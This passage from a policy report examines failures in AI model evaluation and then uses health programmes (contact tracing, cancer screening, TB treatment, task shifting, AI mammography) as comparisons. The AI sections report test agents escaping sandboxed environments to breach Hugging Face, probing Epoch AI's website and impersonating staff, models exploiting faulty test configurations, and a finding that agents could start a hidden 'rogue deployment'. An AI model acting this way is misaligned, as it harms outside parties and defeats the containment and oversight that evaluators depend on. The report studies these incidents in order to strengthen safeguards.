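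| Incident | Who ran the test environment | Who noticed | Time to detection | Testing stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, from April | Irregular | Anthropic, by searching old records | About three months | All cyber evaluations, from 23 July |
| Meta's model | Irregular | Irregular, which told Meta | Not stated | No halt reported |
| Google's model, in May | Irregular | Irregular told Google; Google also says it detected the incidents | About two months | No halt reported |
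| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | A few days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | The evaluation on 20 July; all training and use of the main model by 25 July |

### Stopping and restarting the tests

On 23 July, Anthropic halted work with all its outside cyber evaluators, although only Irregular's environment had caused the incidents. Anthropic soon restarted its internal tests. By 31 August it had also resumed the external ones, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the external halt lasted up to 39 days. That is a long outage for a safeguard that is supposed to check each new model before release, though restarting before anyone understood the fault would have been worse.

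Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and to verify the block before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. The instructions must state what the model may not do, and a monitor must be able to end the run.

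These layers back each other up, so they help most when they don't share a weakness. For example, a monitor that watches network traffic could catch an open connection that everyone believed was closed, while one that only checks the test's settings might repeat the original mistake. The checks also take time, so the same evaluators will probably complete fewer tests.

Some evaluations need internet access to be realistic, so cutting it off is not an option. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In October, agents in an evaluation involving another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that they reached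 no private data. The summer's repairs had not ended such incidents across the industry.

### Evaluators as targets

Access to unreleased models also gives attackers a reason to target an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own, both involving outside attackers rather than AI agents that had escaped from a test.

In March, attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available AI models on METR's account. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR didn't notice at first because its evaluations routinely use huge amounts of computing, and because a developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill or spending limit to alert it.

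In May, somebody warned METR that attackers were probing its systems, possibly to get access to frontier models. METR had also accidentally exposed a database that was supposed to hold only data from public models, but that contained some sensitive model data. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or read any non-public data.

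After the warning, METR switched off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. It has since hired a security lead and plans to add a full-time security engineer. These measures are expensive for a small non-profit, and a smaller evaluator might not be able to afford them. Security risks like this also give AI companies a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators can see, though those limits can also hide faults.

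Outside evaluators can also depend on donated computing. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), says METR and Redwood Research used $400,000 of credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face breach. An evaluator that relies on such credits may have to stop work if the company withdraws them.

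### Would in-house testing be safer?

In-house testing has the same kind of weakness as testing by a contractor, even though it avoids the contractor's own mistakes. The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own environment, and OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after an alarm. When Anthropic reviewed its internal evaluations, it found faulty configurations that models had made use of. None had led to a breach of outside systems, which is a better record than that of Irregular's environment.

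Outsiders also notice things that insiders miss. Hugging Face spotted the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and an independent researcher found the hole in METR's database. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its joint report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people knowing. That finding is a judgement about risk, but no company could have compared all four from the inside.

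These examples support having outsiders check a test, which is separate from running it. Irregular ran the environment, and nobody else confirmed that it was sealed. A company could have a contractor run the test and a second party verify the containment beforehand. The second party would need its own way of checking, because if it only read the contractor's settings, it might repeat the contractor's error. It would also need staff and access, which are both scarce.

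*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) uses the incidents to argue for government-licensed outside verifiers. Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit whose version of this scheme Scholl criticised. Freedman and Hadfield wrote that no independent institution would have discovered what happened if OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet. This seems right about Anthropic, since its victims had noticed nothing, but it is less clear for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already published its own account and was investigating. Because an outside firm left the connection open at Irregular, a licensing scheme would have to inspect the verifiers' test environments and security as well as the AI companies.

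### What incident reports leave out

We can't tell from incident reports whether outside or in-house testing goes wrong more often. Companies publish reports when something goes wrong, but rarely say how many tests ran without trouble. Two incidents would be alarming in ten tests but might not be in a million.

Anthropic published a total of 141,006 runs, but that includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not Irregular was involved. The failure rate in Irregular's environment alone could therefore be much higher than 1 in 23,500. Irregular could help by publishing its own totals. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* refers to "a few interactions" with its test environments, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular didn't specify how many incidents had occurred.

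The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how carefully it searches its records, so a company that reports several incidents has not necessarily had more of them than a company that reports none. Before 23 July, Anthropic would have counted no incidents of this kind.

Even a detailed investigation may cover only part of an incident. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. That account is unflattering, which makes it more believable, but OpenAI still decided what to include.

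### Referring users to crisis lines

Although chatbot companies can pause a risky evaluation for a month, they can't stop people in danger from using their products. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT directs suicidal users to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain, and elsewhere to Find a Helpline, an online directory. Anthropic announced later that year that Claude would show a banner with contacts from ThroughLine, which runs that directory. Outside a few countries, two competing chatbots therefore rely on one supplier, and an outdated phone number could mislead users of both.

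The directory covers well over 100 countries, but a listed service may be closed at night or may not offer help in the user's language. Even 988 offers texting and online chat only in English and Spanish, although callers can use interpreters for many other languages. A company that counts the countries on its list measures only what Tanahashi calls availability.

In the year after 988 launched in July 2022, its average wait across calls, texts and chats fell from roughly two and a half minutes to about 40 seconds, and the line has typically answered around nine in ten calls. If a local centre can't take a call, the system passes it to a backup centre. This works well when one centre is busy, but a widely reported suicide can raise demand everywhere on the same night, leaving the backup centres busy too.

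Chatbots could also add to the demand for 988, the US suicide and crisis line. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose 15 per cent of them live in the United States and one in ten of those contacts 988 when they otherwise wouldn't have. The line would get 18,000 more contacts a week, an increase of nearly a fifth over its first year, when it answered about 5 million, or 96,000 a week. The assumed shares could easily be wrong, and 988 has grown since then, but a change in one chatbot's referral policy could plausibly affect how many staff the line needs.

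Chatbot referrals to helplines may currently fail more often because users never call than because calls go unanswered. A company can count how often its chatbot displays a phone number, but it usually can't see whether the user calls it. In a hypothetical case where one in five referred users calls and the line answers nine in ten calls, 18 per cent of referred users reach a counsellor. Answering every call would raise that to 20 per cent, whereas doubling the share who call would raise it to 36 per cent, provided that the line could handle the extra calls. A good answer rate is therefore weak evidence that referrals work.

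Companies could let users text a counsellor from within the chat. The chatbot could also stay in the conversation until the user reaches somebody, as a partial backup when the line is busy. To learn whether referrals work, a company could ask users later, with their consent, whether they got through. Test calls like the ones that exposed the failures of New York's hotline would be harder to justify, because each one could occupy a counsellor somebody else needs.

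## How staff and facilities limited public health programmes

Health services have long run programmes that rely on a chain of staff and facilities to protect people. The programmes that have to reach people one at a time are a fair comparison for outside review of AI. Cancer screening, for example, protects someone only if a laboratory or a trained person checks them and, often, a clinic somewhere else then treats them, whereas adding fluoride to a city's water protects everyone who drinks it with no extra work per person.

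Public health programmes face supply limits when they lack staff, equipment or money. They face demand limits when people don't use an available service, perhaps because they distrust it, fear stigma, live too far away or don't answer calls from unknown numbers. One way to judge which limit mattered more is to ask whether more resources or more cooperation would have protected more people.

### COVID-19 contact tracing

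Contact tracing starts when somebody tests positive. A tracer asks who they have recently been close to, then asks those people to stay at home. The tracer has to do this within a few days, before the contacts infect others.

England hired contact tracers quickly. In May 2020 the government signed contracts for 3,000 health professionals to interview people who had tested positive, and 18,000 call handlers to phone their contacts. By 17 June the call handlers were working for 1 per cent of their paid time, according to the National Audit Office's *The government's approach to test and trace in England* (2020). The government had assumed that each infected person would name 10 to 30 contacts, but the average was 2.4. Its first contracts gave it no way to reduce the number of call handlers. By September it had cut their number to 10,000, but in September and October they exceeded the target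 of working half their paid time on only one day.

In *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing in the US, 2020*, Lash, Moonan and colleagues (2021) counted how many people American health services reached at each step. They studied 14 sites for about four weeks each. The table compares their totals with England's.

| Step | 14 US sites, June to October 2020 | England, 28 May to 4 November 2020 |
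|---|---|---|
| People who tested positive | 74,185 | 850,000 |
| Reached and asked about contacts | 43,931 (59%) | 630,000 (74%) |
| Contacts identified | 74,839 | 2.1 million |
| Contacts reached | 53,314 (71%) | 1.4 million (66%) |
| Contacts reached per positive test | 0.7 | 1.6 |

England's figures somewhat overstate how many contacts officials reached. When a case was linked to a care home or prison, officials counted the contacts there as reached once they had advised the institution.

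At the American sites, 44 per cent of the people interviewed named no contacts. The programme lost about as many names this way as it did by failing to interview people. If the sites had interviewed everyone and the same share had named contacts, they would have collected about 126,000 names instead of 75,000. If everyone they did interview had named as many contacts as those who named any, they would have collected about 133,000. The second figure is probably too high, because some people who named nobody may have seen nobody.

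Lash and colleagues could not measure staffing, but sites with more cases did worse. A rural service with 40 cases interviewed all of them and got contacts from every one. A suburban department with 8,987 cases interviewed a third and got contacts from 7 per cent. A staff shortage probably explains part of this difference, but the busy departments also served larger populations and relied more on the telephone, so workload may not explain all of it. Lash and colleagues suggest that a department unable to interview most new cases could scale down tracing and move the staff to vaccination.

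*Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Contact Tracing During a Public Health Emergency* lists why investigators in New Haven, Connecticut, never interviewed 879 of 1,705 reported cases. For 527 people, the phone number on record was missing or wrong. Another 201 didn't answer or call back, and 133 refused. Only 18 were missed because the case never reached an investigator, so more callers would have made almost no difference there. Better records could have led to many more interviews.

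England's test and trace programme missed most infected people before tracing began. The National Audit Office estimated that tracers reached about 32 per cent of everyone infected. That estimate implies about 2 million infections, of which tests found roughly 43 per cent. Many infected people had no symptoms, and most of them weren't eligible for a test. The National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021) also reported surveys suggesting that only a minority of people who developed symptoms asked for a test. Laboratories fell behind when schools and universities reopened in September 2020, and the service rationed tests and told some people to travel hundreds of miles for one.

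More contacts were lost at the last step, staying at home, which between 10 and 59 per cent said they had done, depending on the survey. If the people tracers missed had as many contacts as those they reached, then tracers reached about 21 per cent of all contacts (0.32 × 0.66), and between 2 and 12 per cent of all contacts both heard from a tracer and isolated fully. Effective coverage was therefore very low, even though the service had thousands of idle call handlers.

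England's contact tracing service later improved. From December 2020 to April 2021 it reached at least 84 per cent of identified contacts every week, and its tracers and call handlers still spent less than half their paid time working. By then most people who tested positive said they isolated fully, but only 43 per cent of people with symptoms did. Demand was clearly the main limit on tracing in England, while both supply and demand limited testing. In the United States, staff numbers probably limited the busiest health departments, but missing phone numbers and people's reluctance to name contacts were also major obstacles.

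### The spreadsheet failure

In late September 2020, England's call handlers were working for at most 5 per cent of their paid time, but thousands of new cases took days longer than usual to reach the tracers. Public Health England processed positive results in an old Excel file format that holds no more than 65,536 rows, and any cases beyond that limit were lost from the file. Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 cases were left out, or 15 to 20 per cent of the total. The infected people still got their results, but tracing of their contacts was late. Officials expected the delay to affect about 48,000 contacts.

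By chance, some areas had many missing cases and others few. In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, Fetzer and Graeber (2020) compared how the epidemic developed in each and estimated that the failure led to between 127,000 and 185,000 additional infections and between 1,500 and 2,000 additional deaths. They advised against taking these figures at face value, because infections spread between areas and don't grow linearly. In the journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, Fetzer and Graeber (2021) reported that properly traced cases were associated with 63 per cent fewer new infections and 66 per cent fewer deaths over the next six weeks than cases that tracers initially missed.

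Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay*, followed individual people's records instead and found much less harm. Tracers typically finished an affected case six days after the test, compared with three days for other cases. The contacts of affected people were no more likely overall to become infected, go to hospital or die. The clearest difference was in the next round of infections. When a contact fell ill, 7.9 per cent of the people they had met outside their household became infected, compared with 5.9 per cent in the unaffected group.

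Each method has gaps. Findlater and colleagues could follow only named contacts, and only for two steps, while a comparison of areas also counts infections among strangers on a bus and infections weeks later. Their data also included too few deaths to detect a moderate difference, with only 10 among the first contacts of affected people. Several of them worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which took over the tracing service, but that seems to have given them more reason to report that tracing worked than that it made little difference.

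The comparison of areas has a different weakness, because infections were already growing faster in some regions. Fetzer and Graeber checked for this in many ways, but Johns Hopkins' *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, an appraisal of their working paper, warns that unmeasured local differences could still have affected the result. Even their lower estimate implies eight additional infections for every delayed case, which is a lot for a delay of about three days in a system that fully traced only 58 per cent of named contacts even when working normally. An effect that large is possible, since one infection can lead to many others within six weeks, but the true effect was probably smaller.

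A 2025 review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, found the British evidence on contact tracing inconclusive. Twelve modelling studies reported a modest benefit if the service ran well and people complied, but the only natural experiment in the review did not support them.

The failure was on the supply side, but hiring more staff wouldn't have prevented it. Checking that the number of cases leaving one system matched the number arriving in the next would have caught it on the first day.

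### Bowel cancer screening

In the United Kingdom, people of screening age get a bowel cancer test kit by post every two years and return a stool sample. A laboratory measures the blood in the sample, in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool. Anyone whose result is above a threshold can then have a colonoscopy, in which a specialist examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, growths that may become cancer.

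The laboratory can process many samples, but a colonoscopy requires a specialist, a room and often a pathologist to examine any tissue removed. The threshold therefore works like the flagging rule in case review, because the programme can raise it to match referrals to the number of colonoscopies it can do. England set it at 120 when it introduced the current test, and Scotland has used 80 from the start, both with colonoscopy capacity in mind. Elsewhere in Europe, thresholds have ranged from 6 to 180, according to *Colorectal Cancer Screening within Colonoscopy Capacity Constraints*.

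A 2014 pilot referred everyone with a reading of at least 20, so researchers could see what a higher threshold would have missed. *Faecal immunochemical testing in bowel cancer screening* used data from the pilot's 27,238 participants to estimate that a threshold of 20 would catch 82 per cent of cancers and 64 per cent of high-risk polyps, while a threshold of 120 would catch only 48 per cent and 25 per cent. Some people with missed cancers will test positive two years later, but by then the cancer may have spread.

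The pilot would refer 7.8 per cent of participants for colonoscopy at a threshold of 20. England refers about 2 per cent at its threshold of 120, according to Pharmacy.biz's *NHS to lower threshold for bowel cancer screening*. At the lower threshold, the programme would therefore need nearly four times as many colonoscopies to find about 1.7 times as many cancers.

Scotland's threshold of 80 also misses many cancers. *Risk factors and clinical consequences of interval cancers* covers one Scottish region from 2017 to 2021. Doctors diagnosed 546 cancers within two years of a screening test, and the test had been positive in only 289 (53 per cent).

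Demand also affects how many cancers screening catches. In that region, 71 per cent of eligible people took part, with 77 per cent in better-off areas and 59 per cent in poorer ones. If participation in England were also 71 per cent, and non-participants had cancer as often as participants, screening at a threshold of 120 would catch about 34 per cent of cancers (0.71 × 0.48). Full participation would raise this to 48 per cent, while lowering the threshold to 20 would raise it to 58 per cent with participation unchanged. On these figures supply is the larger limit, though they leave out the effect of people who test positive and don't have the colonoscopy.

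England is now lowering its threshold to 80 and should finish by March 2028. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the four governments, recommended a more sensitive test in 2018. The committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented in line with UK NSC* (2026) says the gradual rollout gives screening centres time to recruit staff. Wales has already moved to 80, and Northern Ireland was still at 120 in January 2026.

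Modelling for the government predicts that making bowel cancer screening more sensitive would produce 36 per cent more positive results each year in England and find 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps. After 25 years, there would be 867 fewer deaths from bowel cancer a year. Gunn (2026) reports in *NHS increasing bowel cancer screening sensitivity in England* that the health service plans to offer 35 per cent more screening colonoscopies by 2028. Sites that made the change early have found more than 60 additional cancers and nearly 500 high-risk polyps.

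Each additional colonoscopy will find less than the existing ones do. United Lincolnshire Hospitals' *Changes to bowel cancer screening home-testing to start in April 2026* (2026) gives an expected increase of about 11 per cent in cancers found early. If that is right, the people between the two thresholds will have cancer roughly a third as often as the people England refers now. They will still benefit, because removing a polyp can prevent cancer.

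The committee considers 20 the best threshold and wants programmes to work towards it as capacity allows, according to Cancer Research UK. A lower threshold also sends more people for colonoscopy, which is unpleasant and occasionally injures the bowel. But the gap between 20 and 120 is a fairly direct measure of how much protection is lost because of the shortage, and few programmes have such a precise one.

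### Smear tests in poorer countries

In a smear test, a nurse or doctor takes cells from the cervix, and a trained person in a laboratory examines them under a microscope for abnormal cells that could become cervical cancer. If any look abnormal, the woman returns for a closer examination and a biopsy, and may need to return again for treatment. In rich countries, smear programmes have reduced cervical cancer by 60 to 90 per cent, according to *Predictors of default from follow-up care in a cervical cancer screening program*. In sub-Saharan Africa, there have been few organised efforts to screen women over 30.

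The laboratory is the first obstacle, because somebody has to train and pay the people who read the slides, transport samples to them and return the results. The nurse also has to take a usable sample. In one area of Santiago, Chile, 2,779 of 47,541 smears in 2010 (5.8 per cent) were too poor to give a result, as *Follow-up of women with inadequate Pap smears* reports. These women had to come back before anyone could tell whether they needed treatment.

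When cervical cancer screening and treatment take several visits, more women drop out before each return visit. If a quarter dropped out before the second visit and a quarter of the rest before the third, only 56 per cent of those needing treatment would get it. *The costs of reducing loss to follow-up in South African cervical cancer screening* describes proposals for completing screening and treatment in one or two visits, largely to avoid these losses.

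Real losses can be even larger. Among female sex workers in Lima, Peru, only 30 per cent of those with an abnormal smear had follow-up care. *Barriers to Follow-Up for Abnormal Papanicolaou Smears among Female Sex Workers* found that shame, cost and lost working days were about as common among women who sought follow-up as among those who didn't. The obstacles it identified were that women never received their results, the clinic kept no record of who had received them, and women didn't understand what the results meant. In Nicaragua, the main reasons for missing follow-up included postponement by the clinic, pregnancy, money, and a lack of electricity or instruments.

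A programme in Rwanda shows that a different test doesn't remove all of these problems. It tested for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, so nobody had to read slides. *Screen, Notify, See, and Treat* gives the losses at each step:

| Step | Women who completed it | Women who did not, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Positive HPV test, then examination | 780 of 874 | 11 had no working contact details; 83 were still waiting because of scheduling conflicts |
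| Abnormal examination, then freezing treatment | 151 of 204 | 53 had to wait because staff were not comfortable with the procedure or the gas was short |

Some of the scheduling conflicts may have been the women's own, but the clinics caused all the delays in treatment. The biggest loss came earlier, at the testing stage. The programme tested 7,520 women in just over a year, at most 11 per cent of the female population in any of its five hospital districts.

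Supply therefore seems to have been the main limit on cervical screening in poor countries, but this is less certain than it looks because women who are never offered a test can't refuse it. When few tests are available, they may go mainly to women who want one, and reluctance among the rest shows up only as the service grows.

### Watching tuberculosis patients take their pills

Treatment for ordinary tuberculosis takes about six months. Patients often feel better long before they are cured, and if they stop treatment early, the disease can return or become resistant to the drugs. From the 1990s, the World Health Organization promoted a strategy called DOTS, in which a health worker watches the patient swallow the pills. Pasipanodya and Gumbo (2013), in *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Administered vs Directly Observed Therapy Effect on Microbiologic Failure*, list its other parts as political commitment,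 better laboratories, a steady supply of good drugs, and records of how patients and the programme are doing.

Daily observation over six months of treatment requires about 180 supervised doses per patient. If each takes ten minutes of a health worker's time, a clinic with 100 patients needs nearly 17 hours of staff time a day, or about three people who do little else. Patients also have to travel to the clinic every day, including days when they could be earning. A patient who attended 95 per cent of visits, which is very good attendance, would still miss nine.

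Drug-resistant tuberculosis usually takes longer to treat than other forms of the disease. In Uganda, patients who have it report to the nearest health facility every day. Wekesa, Sekaggya-Wiltshire and colleagues (2023) call this arrangement very costly in *Comparing adherence to MDR-TB treatment among patients on self-administered therapy*.

Most trials have not found that watching tuberculosis patients take their pills cures more of them. Pasipanodya and Gumbo pooled ten studies, five of them randomised trials, and found that observation was no better than unsupervised treatment at preventing treatment failure, relapse or drug resistance. *Does directly observed therapy improve tuberculosis treatment?* looked at four systematic reviews, including that one, and found very little high-quality evidence in favour of observation. One review did conclude that observation improved cure rates,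 but based this on one randomised trial and two weaker studies.

Non-randomised studies have been more favourable to observation. In one of the four reviews, eight observational studies suggested that it worked better, while four randomised trials showed no significant difference. The most likely explanation is that the groups differed in other ways. Patients who can get to a clinic every day may be healthier or live closer, and a clinic that can supervise every dose may be better run.

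The trials tested only one part of DOTS, and patients in the unsupervised groups still had drugs, tests and some contact with staff, so the results don't show that tuberculosis patients need no help. Neither supervised nor unsupervised treatment can cure a patient whose clinic has run out of pills. The trials suggest that when patients already have the drugs, health workers may have better uses for their time than watching patients take them.

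Programmes observed patients taking their pills to address a limit on demand, the tendency of patients to stop treatment. Observation took up the time of staff, who were often scarce. It could also reduce demand, because patients who couldn't manage the daily journey might miss doses they would have taken at home. For patients already on treatment, the time and persistence it required seem to have been the main limit. For people whom no laboratory had diagnosed, the first limit was the supply of services, and observation did not help them.

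### How staff affect demand

Whether people answer a call and cooperate can depend on who is calling and what they can offer, so a refusal or an unanswered call does not necessarily show a limit on demand. In ten English areas, local council teams reached between 47 and 91 per cent of the infected people whom the national tracing service had failed to reach. The Local Government Association, which represents councils and wanted a bigger role for them, published these examples, so the results may be better than average. But the head of the national service acknowledged that local teams consistently reached a higher share.

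The American service that got contacts from all 40 of its cases used investigators whom local people already trusted, and they often went door to door. Tracers in North Carolina worked by telephone, and *COVID-19 Contact Tracing in Two Counties* suggests that this made it harder to win people's trust. It adds that people may have withheld names to spare their contacts quarantine and lost wages.

Trust seems to have helped with cervical screening as well. In a rural study in Bhutan that used HPV tests, only 11 of the 264 women who tested positive (about 4 per cent) missed their follow-up examination. In other poorer countries, the figure has sometimes been 25 to 30 per cent. *Human papillomavirus testing on self‐collected samples to detect high‐grade cervical lesions* attributes the high attendance to people's trust in the health system and their close contact with local health workers, but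 warns that a larger government campaign might lose more women to follow-up than this well-supported study did.

Money can also persuade people to cooperate who would otherwise refuse. From September 2020, England offered £500 to people on low incomes who would lose pay by isolating. In one week that autumn it received 6,466 applications and declined about 3,000. A worker who broke isolation because they couldn't afford ten days without pay would count as non-compliant in a survey, but they might have stayed at home if the scheme had had a larger budget.

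England therefore had too many tracers in the national service and too few in some council teams. Thousands of call handlers read from a script and spent most of their shifts waiting. Directors of public health said some council teams didn't have enough staff to process the cases that the national service passed to them.

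## Trials and natural experiments on easing staff shortages in health care

Total staff numbers were a poor guide to what limited England's tracing programme. A more direct way to find what limits a service is to ease one shortage and see whether more people get care. Health services have done this by giving doctors' work to nurses, letting patients take their own samples, having AI sort scans, and dropping a rule about who may prescribe a drug.

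### Nurses in place of doctors

In the 2000s, South Africa had too few doctors to prescribe antiretroviral drugs, which keep HIV under control, and many patients died waiting for treatment. One response was task shifting, or moving work from scarce, highly trained staff to people with less training or to machines.

The CIPRA-SA trial tested whether nurses could look after HIV patients on antiretroviral drugs as well as doctors. Researchers at two clinics randomly assigned 812 patients to a nurse or a doctor and followed them for a median of 120 weeks. According to *Nurse versus doctor management of HIV-infected patients receiving antiretroviral therapy (CIPRA-SA)* (2010), treatment failed for 48 per cent of the nurses' patients and 44 per cent of the doctors'. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of failure over time, was 1.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.33.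 The whole interval was below 1.40, the limit the researchers had set beforehand for accepting nurses' care as no worse, but the rate of treatment failure could still have been up to a third higher among the nurses' patients.

The definition of failure was broad, and about 16 per cent of all patients counted as failures because they missed appointments or dropped out, according to aidsmap's *Nurse management of ART matches doctor care in South African trial*. Ten of the nurses' patients and 11 of the doctors' patients died. Doctors had started every patient's treatment before the trial assigned anyone to a nurse, so the result applies only to monitoring treatment.

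In the STRETCH trial, reported in *Task shifting of antiretroviral treatment from doctors to primary-care nurses* (2012), Fairall, Bachmann and colleagues randomly divided 31 clinics in the Free State province into two groups. Nurses at 16 clinics had extra training and could start and renew prescriptions for antiretroviral drugs, while at the other 15 only doctors could. Among patients already on the drugs, 71 per cent at the nurses' clinics had HIV under control a year later, compared with 70 per cent at the doctors' clinics.

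The trial also aimed to prevent deaths among people waiting for treatment, but it found no clear reduction (hazard ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.76 to 1.15). Nurses started treatment for only 965 of the 3,712 patients treated at their clinics, or 18 per cent of all the patients waiting there. The share of waiting patients who started treatment was only 6 points higher than at the doctors' clinics (69 against 63 per cent), and that gap could be due to chance. Many of the nurses' patients would therefore probably have got treatment from a doctor anyway.

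Fairall and colleagues give several reasons. Many nurses hesitated to start treatment when they could refer the patient to a doctor. The province was also sending more doctors to clinics during the trial. By the middle of the trial, 11 of the 15 comparison clinics had a doctor on site who could start treatment, compared with 7 of the 16 nurses' clinics. The province then ran out of money for the drugs, so for three months no patients could start treatment, however many prescribers a clinic had.

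The nurses' clinics did better in other ways. They diagnosed tuberculosis in 20 per cent of waiting patients, against 13 per cent elsewhere, and kept more patients in care. The risk of death was 27 per cent lower among the healthier waiting patients, but this result was of borderline statistical significance. Chen and Alam (2019) reanalysed the data with other statistical methods in *STRETCHing HIV treatment*. The main findings held, but the benefit to healthier patients was significant with only some of the methods.

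South Africa allowed nurses across the country to start patients on antiretroviral treatment from 2010. *Treatment Outcomes and Costs of Providing Antiretroviral Therapy* later compared one nurse-run clinic with one hospital clinic. After a year, 76.5 per cent of patients at the nurse-run clinic were alive and in care, against 74.2 per cent at the hospital, and each such patient cost $238 a year, compared with $428. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, but two sites are too few to represent a country. Task shifting also eased the shortage of doctors partly by taking up nurses' time. *Clinical mentoring to improve quality of care provided at three NIM-ART facilities* describes the strain on nurses, who already had long queues and now needed training and support for the additional work.

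### Samples taken at home

Cervical screening needs less staff time if women take their own samples for an HPV test. Arrossi and colleagues (2015) reported a trial in Jujuy, Argentina, in which community health workers offered some women a home kit and advised others to visit a clinic. Within six months, 86 per cent of the first group had a test, compared with 20 per cent of the second.

A woman who tests positive at home still needs somebody to examine her. If 30 per cent of these women in Jujuy were not examined, as has sometimes happened in poorer countries, the kits would still lead to examinations for about 60 per cent of all women with the virus (0.86 × 0.7), three times what the clinic-based approach could achieve with perfect attendance. The clinics would also have three times as many women to examine, so a shortage of staff to take samples could become a shortage of staff to examine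 and treat patients.

Home kits made less difference in a richer setting. Winer and colleagues (2019) mailed kits to women in Washington State who were overdue for screening, and 26 per cent had a test within six months, against 17 per cent of those who got only the usual reminders. Doctors found serious abnormalities in 12 of the women who were sent kits and 8 of those who were not. That difference could easily be due to chance, even though the trial included nearly 20,000 women, because serious abnormalities were rare.

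HIV self-tests can also reach people who avoid clinics. In Kenya, Masters and colleagues (2016) gave women at maternity clinics self-tests to take home to their partners. The women reported that 91 per cent of the partners then had a test, compared with 52 per cent when the women took home only an invitation to a clinic. A man who tests positive still has to visit a clinic for confirmation and treatment, even if he has been avoiding clinics.

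### AI and the second radiologist

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial, which recruited about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022, tested whether AI could identify the scans that need only one reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the results up to the end of screening. The AI system scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan in the highest-risk group, about a tenth of the total, and one read each of the others. The system also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans, and radiologists were told to look at these marks only after reading the scan themselves.

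Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number in each group.

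| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In one trial, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. This is much better evidence than exists for any automated audit of AI, because the trial was large and randomised, and it followed the women for two years to check for cancers the radiologists had missed.

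The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than some reports suggest. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the rate was about 12 per cent lower with AI. But the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20 per cent worse on this measure, and it narrowly succeeded.

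Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. All of them contribute to the rise in sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer. Earlier detection therefore probably explains more of the gap between 76 and 11 than harmless cancers do, though longer follow-up would help to settle this.

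The trial used one AI system and one type of X-ray machine in one country. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading these scans, and less experienced readers might follow a wrong AI score more readily. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of AI reading scans without a radiologist and found an average accuracy of 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It estimates that accuracy in a new setting could range from 0.73 to 0.96, and advises every programme to test a system locally first. England began a larger trial in November 2026 that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

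Even if the results hold elsewhere, they won't end the shortage of radiologists. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway for *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Reading screening mammograms took 6.5 person-years in 2024, only 9 per cent of the radiologists' working time, because each reading takes a minute or less. Each mammogram has two readers, so replacing one with AI would save 4.5 per cent of the radiologists' time.

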